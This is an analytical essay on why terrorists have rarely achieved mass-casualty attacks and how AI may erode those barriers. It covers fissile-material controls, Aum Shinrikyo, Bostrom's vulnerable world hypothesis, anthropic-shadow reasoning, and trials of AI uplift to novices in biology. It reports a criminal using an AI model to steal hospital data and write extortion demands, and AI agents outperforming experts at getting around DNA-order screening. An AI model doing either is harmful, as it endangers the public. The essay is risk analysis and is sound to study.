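This does not mean that any three physicists could build a bomb. The participants ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and had Livermore's computers to help with calculations, and nobody tried to build their design. Four or five weapons experts consulted for *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) agreed that a small group would find building a bomb difficult even if it already had the material. But Robert Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, thought a terrorist group could do it with enough technical skill and money.

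Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, is unusually easy to control. Mined uranium is not suitable for a bomb and plutonium hardly exists in nature, so producing material for a bomb requires large industrial plants. Few organisations own such plants, satellites and inspectors have a good chance of finding them, and their operators can keep track of how much they make. A terrorist group would have to steal or buy the material.

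Controls on fissile material have sometimes failed. Smugglers brought small amounts out of the former Soviet Union, often to sell to undercover German agents. Leitenberg suggests that the agents' offers created much of the trade, since it seems to have stopped when the operations ended. No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough for a bomb. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines a world in which nobody needs such material to make a nuclear weapon.

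### Why has there been no nuclear war since 1945?

Nuclear-armed states have not used these weapons in war since August 1945. The main possible explanations are treaties, deterrence, a taboo against using them, and luck. Control of material can't explain it, because these states already have the weapons.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is probably part of the reason, because nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them and lets inspectors check its nuclear plants. Some of these countries would have held back anyway, because a bomb was too expensive or the United States had promised to defend them. The treaty does not forbid the five nuclear powers it recognises from using their weapons. It helps to explain the absence of nuclear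 war only indirectly, by limiting the number of governments that could start one.

Deterrence explains restraint between nuclear powers more directly. The United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other could strike back even after a surprise attack. But it doesn't easily explain why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan, or the United States in Vietnam, without using nuclear weapons on enemies that had none. Fear of the Soviet Union may have contributed to American restraint in Vietnam.

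Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders gradually came to see using nuclear weapons as morally unacceptable. That could help explain why they did not use them in wars against weaker enemies, but leaders also doubted that the weapons would be useful in a guerrilla war and feared setting a precedent. The taboo seems weak among the American public. In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would kill two million civilians but spare 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 per cent said they would approve of the strike.

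Several near-accidents suggest that luck mattered too. In October 1962, American warships were forcing a Soviet submarine to the surface when, by some accounts, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. These cases could also count as safeguards that worked, since sensible people were in the right places.

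Eight decades without a nuclear war do not establish how large the danger was, and the same is true of the absence of another world war. Even if the risk of nuclear war had been 3.6 per cent every year, the world would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding one for that long.

Deterrence and the taboo would do little to stop a small group intent on mass killing, so the scarcity of fissile material has mattered most against such groups.

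### Aum Shinrikyo

Chemical and biological weapons do not need fissile material. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both, with far more money and staff than most terrorist groups have. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult.

Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in the mid-1980s. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) cites Japanese government estimates that the group amassed about $1 billion in assets. Its "ministry" of science reportedly had more than 300 members. Asahara at first taught that his followers could prevent the apocalypse, and later that only they would survive it. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, traces the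 decision to bring about the apocalypse back to 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes.

That year, cult members drove trucks past American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in a residential district. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the bacteria were a harmless strain used in vaccines. Police took samples but did not test them until after the 1995 attack.

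The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports that 13 people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured in Tokyo. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 deaths and about 6,000 people who sought medical attention, some of whom may have been frightened but unhurt.

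The Tokyo attack could have been much worse. The Senate staff found that the cult attacked because sympathisers in the armed forces had warned it of a police raid, and Leitenberg says it used hastily made sarin. Even so, the cult killed few people for the money it spent. A month later, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a home-made truck bomb.

Danzig attributed the difference between the two programmes to the skills they needed. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The head of the biological work had trained with viruses, not bacteria. Other leaders often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The police were "remarkably lax", but their occasional actions still seriously disrupted the cult's weapons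 work. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid.

### Is hands-on skill still a barrier?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that skill and organisation had held back states as well as terrorists. Her more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, explains why. Written instructions leave out much of what a skilled scientist does, including habits the scientist may not be aware of. Other knowledge belongs to a team, which loses it when its members separate. Instructions also have to be adapted to each laboratory.

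Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A factory in Kazakhstan received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed the weapon, but took five years to produce its own version. The designers had to come and work beside the factory's staff, and adapting the process to local conditions then took years of testing. A secret group has more trouble learning this way, because it cannot easily recruit experts, ask outsiders for advice or let its members talk freely.

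Later groups' failures fit this account. Leitenberg found that al-Qaeda gave its biological work in Afghanistan to a former medical technician, who achieved nothing. Iraqi insurgents hired two chemists, but both were incompetent. The Islamic State group made mustard agent in 2015, when it controlled the city of Mosul and had plenty of money. The agent was of poor quality, and Leitenberg found no reports of deaths from it. Adalja (2015) recalls in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that an official American commission predicted in 2008 that there would be a terrorist attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No mass-casualty attack of that kind took place.

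Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples may set too high a standard for a successful weapon. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, mostly praise her 2014 book on the subject, but one reviewer, Jacques Hymans, objects that the book never defines success. Armies want a weapon that is predictable and spares their own troops, whereas a terrorist may want only to kill many people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Hymans says it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city, even though, by the book's account, the Soviet programme was still years from large-scale tests of its anthrax weapon.

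The barrier also does little to stop someone who already has the skill. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the army's main biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. The sender disclosed the anthrax in some of the letters, so he probably wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible.

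Other researchers think the barrier is falling or was never very high. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* states that the money and expertise needed for biological weapons have been declining sharply for nearly a century. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that words can convey most of what a determined amateur needs, and that AI models can already supply those words. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemistry to make a bomb.

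In 2011 Anders Breivik killed eight people in Oslo with a bomb he had made, then shot dead most of his 69 other victims on a nearby island. His case shows that a patient amateur can learn some demanding chemistry. It is weaker evidence about biology, since Aum also succeeded with chemistry but failed with living organisms. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument explains the past better than it predicts the future, because her evidence comes mostly from programmes that ended in the 1990s or earlier. Laboratories can now buy many things that scientists once had to make, which removes some of the need for skill but also lets suppliers screen orders.

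### How much did each barrier contribute?

| Barrier | Clearest evidence | Confidence that it saved many lives | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | no terrorist group has obtained enough fissile material for a bomb | high for nuclear weapons, low for biological ones | few groups are known to have tried hard to get it |
| Skill | Aum's biological programme, the Soviet factory in Kazakhstan | fairly high up to the 2000s | trained insiders already have it, and some tasks have become easier |
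| Organisation | false progress reports in Aum, facilities dismantled for fear of a raid | moderate | a better-run group might have avoided these problems |
| Motive | few anarchists killed anyone, although dynamite was easy to get | high | one exception could outweigh all the people who held back |
| Luck | nuclear near-accidents, the wind at Sverdlovsk | moderate | nobody can measure how close these events came to disaster |

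The ratings are rough judgements, partly because the barriers overlap. As Bleek points out, Aum failed at so many steps that fixing any one would probably not have been enough. If a group has to clear four independent hurdles, with a one-in-five chance at each, its overall chance is one in 625. Removing one hurdle raises that to one in 125. A very good scientist who doubles the group's chances at all four hurdles raises the overall chance to about one in 39. A source of general competence can therefore help a group more than a breakthrough at a single step.

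The record of failure also covers very few attempts. If five groups have seriously tried to kill thousands of people with chemical or biological weapons and none has succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. At that rate, five failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

The small number of attempts therefore matters at least as much as their failure. Most violent groups want territory, recruits or concessions, and guns and explosives serve those aims more reliably. Publicity may change which weapons they choose. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Asahara, after years of failure, came to suspect that the American warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

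## Does the past tell us anything about a weapon that one person could use?

Aum Shinrikyo had about $1 billion and hundreds of scientific staff, yet it never made a working biological weapon. Its failure is a poor guide to a weapon so simple that one angry person could make it alone. History has no example of such a weapon, so any forecast about one has to rely on records of other things.

### The urn of inventions

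*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care. LessWrong's entry on the hypothesis quotes Bertrand Russell raising a similar worry in 1945, when he asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society must destroy itself.

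The main example is Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to explain the danger to persuade other physicists to keep quiet. If governments had closed physics departments, the expelled students would have guessed why. Nobody could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, and the authorities execute anyone they catch with the materials.

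Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

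A weapon can be a black ball without being trivially easy to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom expects that civilisation would last only a few years if the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release.

### The chance that at least one person attacks

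Very small individual risks add up across a large population. Suppose that each able person carries out an attack with probability p in a given year. The chance that one person does not attack is 1 − p, and the chance that none of N people does is (1 − p)^N, so

chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million, this gives:

| People able to attack | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance in ten years |
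|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | more than 99.99% |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.99% | practically certain |

Kurzman estimates that roughly one in a million of the world's Muslims joined Islamist terrorist groups each year in the decade after 2001. Very few of those recruits wanted to end civilisation, so the share of people who would use the worst weapons could be far lower. But if ten million people could use such a weapon, each person's yearly chance of doing so, p, would have to be one in ten billion to hold the overall yearly chance at 0.1 per cent.

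Ordinary improvements in defence achieve little when very many people could use the weapon. If guards and detectors stop four attempts in five, the yearly chance of a successful attack falls from 63 to 18 per cent when a million people could use it, but only to 86 per cent when ten million could. Better norms would also achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would choose to destroy civilisation, would cut the risk from such weapons by only 5 to 10 per cent. Halving their number helps only if the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation lies between the old total and the new one, and nobody knows whether that number is one, a hundred or a hundred thousand.

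The formula assumes that people act independently and that p is the same for everyone, and neither is quite true. Hijackers, for example, copied one another. If able people acted in groups of ten, with either all or none of each group attacking, the yearly chance of at least one attack among a million people would fall from 63 to about 10 per cent, but each group that attacked would make ten attacks. Ability and motive may also be linked. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that the two rarely occur in the same person, in which case the formula would overestimate the risk. It would underestimate the risk if some people acquired the skill in order to attack.

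Uncertainty about p itself lowers the yearly chance. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, its average is still one in a million, but the chance for a million people is 43 per cent instead of 63.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applied the same formula to biology. It searched PubMed, an index of medical research, and found about 180,000 people who had each written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them could end civilisation, and had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation would have an even chance of ending within about four years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) considers the case where an attack would also need a great deal of money, so that only 2,755 people or organisations could attempt it. The period would then be 251 years instead of four.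 But if just one of the 2,755 were a determined attacker, with a 15 per cent chance of attacking each year, it would fall back to 4.2 years.

These figures show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions, but they are poor forecasts. Nobody is known to be able to make a pathogen that would end civilisation, and writing papers about genetics is a crude measure of that ability. If the assumptions about the 180,000 authors had been true when Sotos ran the search in August 2017, the world would have had about a one-in-five chance of lasting until now. Its survival is evidence against those assumptions, but doesn't rule them out.

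### Bostrom's remedy

Deterrence fails against people who do not care what happens to them, and persuasion would have to work on every one of them. Bostrom therefore concludes that only two changes would give general protection. States would need preventive policing good enough to catch almost anyone who began preparing an attack, and some form of global governance would have to compel every state to adopt such policing, because one state's refusal would expose all the others.

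Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. It would have to exist before the weapon did, since a blogger could spread a dangerous discovery within hours.

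False alarms would be a serious problem. If one person in a million is a plotter, the world has about 8,200 of them. A system that caught them all but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would also flag 8.2 million innocent people, about a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people per plotter. To meet that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

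Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance is a danger to liberty. It could protect a despot from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If the wrong group captured a world government, no rival state would remain to show that people could live differently. Bostrom suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, but does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall. One reader commenting on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objected that it treated positions Bostrom only analyses as his recommendations. Another commenter pointed out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could defeat a biological black ball without mass surveillance.

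The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of strong government but not for new harms. Bostrom says little about the harms because they are already well known, but Hanson answers that the future may hold unfamiliar ones too. Lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law, and it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent against one it would cause.

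This is a strong objection to building anything like the Panopticon now. Even if Rummel's estimate is twice the true figure, governments killed more than 80 million people in the twentieth century with much weaker tools. The objection has much less force against the partial measures that Bostrom also lists, such as background checks in certain laboratories, or leaving the manufacture of DNA to a few closely monitored companies.

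### Eighty years without a catastrophe

The world has gone about 80 years since the first atomic bombs without a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale. Like the absence of nuclear war, this record is compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a constant yearly risk of up to about 3.7 per cent, because at that risk the chance of 80 years without a catastrophe is (1 − 0.037)^80, or about 5 per cent. A yearly risk of 3.7 per cent would give about an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 50 years.

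The true risk could also be a thousand times smaller, since a risk that small would very probably have produced the same record. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war. Near misses add some information, but experts interpret them differently. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a list of such incidents, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of war was very low all along.

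For a weapon that one person could use, the number of people who have been able to attack matters as much as the number of years. Suppose that 1,000 scientists have been able to make a terrible weapon for 80 years and none has used it. Those 80,000 person-years without an attack are compatible with each scientist having up to about a one in 27,000 chance of attacking in a given year. If a million people of the same kind gained the ability, that record would not rule out 37 attacks a year.

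The commenter gwern made a related point in reply to Tabarrok's essay on the stability of the offence–defence balance. Physicists have little doubt that a state could build bombs far larger than any in today's arsenals, or bombs designed to poison whole regions with fallout. Nobody has used one, but the relevant sample is the few governments that could have considered it, rather than the billions of people who have lived since 1945.

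### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think a clean record is even weaker evidence than this, because nobody would survive a total catastrophe to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate the risk of extinction, mainly from natural causes such as asteroids. For example, if 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50 per cent chance of a giant volcanic eruption that only one population in ten survives, about 500 would have no eruption, and 50 of the others would survive one. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, one in eleven would have an eruption in its past. Inhabitants who took that as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody ever survived an eruption, every history would be clean, and the paper concludes that past frequencies would then deserve no confidence. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*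 (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) gives a similar warning about the four billion years that life on Earth has survived.

Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survival suggests that the danger is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. A hypothetical Martian, Jill, has watched Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen its inhabitants die out, but they survived for a very long time, so she reasonably concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. The only difference is that he could not have observed the inhabitants dying out, and Thomas argues that this gives him no reason to conclude otherwise.

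A commenter called Trammell gave a numerical example in the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a post about the paper. In a simplified version, life has a one-in-two chance of ending in the first period on each of 1,000 dangerous planets, and a one-in-ten chance on each of 1,000 safer ones. Life survives on 500 of the dangerous planets and 900 of the safer ones. Survivors who don't know which kind of planet they are on should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 50 to 36 per cent. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden showed that if there is more than one inhabited planet, a disputed way of reasoning about one's place among all observers gives a slightly higher figure, about 38 per cent in his example, though he considers that method unreasonable. Toby Crisford had also concluded, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, that the simple estimate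 is probably sound.

Thomas's argument seems right, and even if it is wrong, the issue matters less for weapons than for asteroids. The shadow could hide only events that leave no survivors. An attack that killed a billion people would leave seven billion who knew about it. The record of the past 80 years is weak evidence mainly because it is short and few people had the means to cause a catastrophe.

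### Is there a trend towards deadlier individuals?

Hanson also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He had yet to see a data series that supported the warning, common in the technology industry, that guns, germs, planes and hacking let small groups do ever more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who says that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg found that Dupuy's index of weapon lethality rises very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

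Kelly exaggerates, since the Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 people by crashing an airliner, a means nobody had in the Roman Empire. But he has a point, because fire is one of the oldest weapons and one person can still kill many people with it. In 2003 a man set light to petrol on an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, and caused 192 deaths.

Hanson's demand for data is a fair reply to anyone who claims that individuals are already becoming more dangerous, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, who claims only that a black ball may exist. In 1944, a graph of the largest explosion that people could set off would have given little warning of the atomic bomb a year later. Better warning signs would be the cost, time and skill needed to make a weapon, which can fall for years before anyone uses it.

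Tabarrok places the burden of proof on those who predict a break with the past, and the flat long-run record of war deaths justifies some scepticism about each new alarm. We can estimate how much in the same way as we estimate risk from a clean record. If there have been 20 major technological revolutions and none was a black ball, then at 95 per cent confidence the chance of the next one being a black ball could still be as high as 14 per cent. That is far too high to ignore, but low enough to require specific evidence before taking drastic action.

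The past is also a poor match for this danger because, as Wei Dai pointed out, someone who wants to destroy the world has nothing to defend. David Manheim added that if the need to defend oneself explains past stability, biological weapons in such a person's hands are more worrying, because that stabilising force would be missing. Another commenter, finm, suggested that more powerful technology may cause larger swings in both directions, which is dangerous if the world cannot recover from one of them.

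### What carries over to a new weapon

The past is most useful for estimating how often people try to kill strangers in large numbers. Billions of people have had access to knives, fire and cars for generations, and very few have tried. This estimate draws on a vast number of person-years. The rate should be roughly the same for new weapons of similar power, although publicity and easier access can raise it.

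Streets are safe because few people attempt to kill, but the same low rate of attempts would not make a weapon tolerable if one person could use it to kill millions. One successful attack a year that killed 1,000 people would add about 0.2 per cent to the world's roughly 450,000 annual homicides. If the same attack killed ten million, it would cause as many deaths in a day as 22 years of homicide.

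Past adaptation is a useful guide to a new weapon if the harm from each use is similarly limited. Airlines and car makers learned from repeated accidents whose losses society could absorb, and people might adapt in much the same way to a weapon that killed dozens at a time. They could not safely learn by trial and error from one that killed millions.

Average deaths in war are the least relevant evidence about a weapon that one person could use, because they mostly reflect governments and armies that had territory to hold and enemies who could strike back. Failed weapons programmes are more relevant, but the conditions that made them fail can change. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with bacteria are a reason to expect few successful attacks only as long as making biological weapons requires skills that few people have.

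## Which of these defences does AI weaken?

AI models can now explain laboratory work to almost anyone, so the skills that Aum Shinrikyo lacked may not stay scarce. Other defences depend on conditions that AI could change. Plotters have usually needed helpers, police have needed to identify offenders, most criminals have had to act in person, and governments have relied on the citizens they protect. By late 2026 AI had clearly weakened some of these conditions in fraud and computer crime, but there was much less evidence about mass killing.

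### Skill and motive

Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that such people rarely want to kill strangers, and that the disturbed loners who do want to kill strangers rarely have the training or discipline. A good enough AI model could give a virologist's skill to loners who lack a virologist's reasons for restraint.

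Amodei's argument builds on *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require neither rare materials nor large facilities, which would lead to "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". No individual has carried out an attack on that scale in the 26 years since. Amodei mainly adds that AI could break the link between ability and temperament.

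An invented example shows how much that link matters. Suppose a country of 100 million adults has 10,000 people who could make a terrible weapon, and one adult in 100,000 would like to use one. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. If skilled people are ten times less likely to have the motive, it is 0.01. Now suppose AI gives the skill to one adult in ten, regardless of motive. The expected number rises from 0.01 to 100, a 10,000-fold increase. Breaking the link accounts for a factor of 10, and the larger number of able people accounts for the remaining factor of 1,000. The worry therefore holds even if virologists are no more restrained than anyone else.

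Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use AI this way may not want to. A contagious weapon might infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular victims. It also does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and making it could take months, which they lack the patience for. Consistent with this, most terrorist groups have preferred guns and explosives. But Amodei calls this lack of motive "very flimsy protection", because the September 2001 hijackers were patient and one exception would be enough. He thinks an attack probably will not come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

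### Trials with beginners

Amodei's argument requires AI to give beginners uplift, meaning more ability to cause harm than they could gain from other available help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and neither group received instructions for the experiments.

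Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks and got further at nearly every intermediate step. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

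AI makes a much larger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice directing them, so the novices did not get all the help the models could have given. The sample was small, though, and ten of the participants supplied the answers for most of the question sets.

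The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for those with only the internet. The success rates differ by less than the odds do. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54 per cent of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. The institute also says that AI can help novices succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but the report does not give the sample sizes or success rates needed to compare this with the 2025 trial.

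The gap between computer and laboratory results may exist because beginners lack hands-on skill or because the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks to test these explanations. In one task, participants had to work out on a computer which components to combine, then combine them by hand. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right components but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the manual work was the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong components, and only 29 people used the right components and method in their last attempts.

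The success rate at the manual step could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, instead of 12 in 56, or 21 per cent. But the 29 may have been the more careful participants, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, the reanalysis shows that the trial measured the faults of the 2025 models as well as the difficulty of laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The null result is therefore weak evidence about current models.

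### What hands-on skill and materials still prevent

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) divide laboratory skill into parts that take very different times to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a long procedure without missing a step, and years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only the easier skills.

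That division is useful, but the trial is a reason to be cautious about the conclusion. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory, eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and only nine of 153 completed the core tasks. A secret attacker would also have to find a laboratory, buy supplies without attracting attention and then turn a pathogen into a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of the Soviet anthrax programme shows that adapting a known process can take even experts a long time.

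People with some skill may gain more from AI than beginners do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that university-level training helps people ask precise questions and recognise poor answers. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who have substantial resources. It also judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models did. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, with money and some trained staff, may therefore be a more immediate concern than a disturbed loner.

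The difficulty of obtaining fissile material remains the strongest barrier to nuclear weapons. Designing a bomb was never the hardest part, and enriching uranium requires large industrial plants that software cannot replace. AI might help thieves defeat a storage site's computer security, but they would still have to get the material past guards and detectors.

The need to obtain materials offers much less protection in biology. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled a request containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The 2026 review reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on a test of getting around the checks on such orders. Automated laboratories may also reduce the need for manual skill, although a laboratory that runs experiments for outsiders can refuse suspicious requests.

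In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other barriers to matter, which seems reasonable, but nobody has data to check the factor of two.

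### Doing without accomplices

Anyone who knows about a plot can tell the police or refuse to help. Suppose each accomplice has a 10 per cent chance of informing. A plot with ten accomplices then stays secret with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If software does the work of eight of them, the chance of staying secret rises to 81 per cent, and someone who needs no help avoids this risk entirely. Recruiting is also risky, because a recruit may be an undercover officer.

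AI has already replaced accomplices in some computer crime. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to threaten to publish it. The model helped to break into networks, choose which files to steal and write the ransom demands, work that would previously have taken a team. The criminal might have managed some of this alone, but more slowly.

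The change could be more dangerous in governments than in gangs. Amodei argues that autocrats have had to rely on people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. In August 1991, officers of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament during a coup, and the coup collapsed within days. Armed drones would carry out such an order. But human refusal has been a much weaker defence than this example suggests, as Reserve Police Battalion 101's massacre at Józefów showed.

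Most people who attack alone have also told someone. In a 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that in almost two-thirds of cases, family or friends knew that the person intended to take part in terrorism. Many lone attackers want understanding or admiration as well as practical help. AI would remove the protection this gives only if attackers confided in it instead of in other people.

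A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can also report users who seem dangerous. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed that September, in which Anthropic blocked scientists from using Claude for worrying biological research. The scientists' intentions are uncertain, but the company could see what they asked. A company may still not warn the police. OpenAI banned an account belonging to the person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Months before the killings, it considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not indicate an imminent threat. If someone runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on a private computer, no company sees what they ask.

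### Fraud and forged evidence

Punishment deters people only if the authorities can find the right person. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with AI forgeries of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. People had relied on a familiar face and voice as an informal identity check, which AI has made unreliable.

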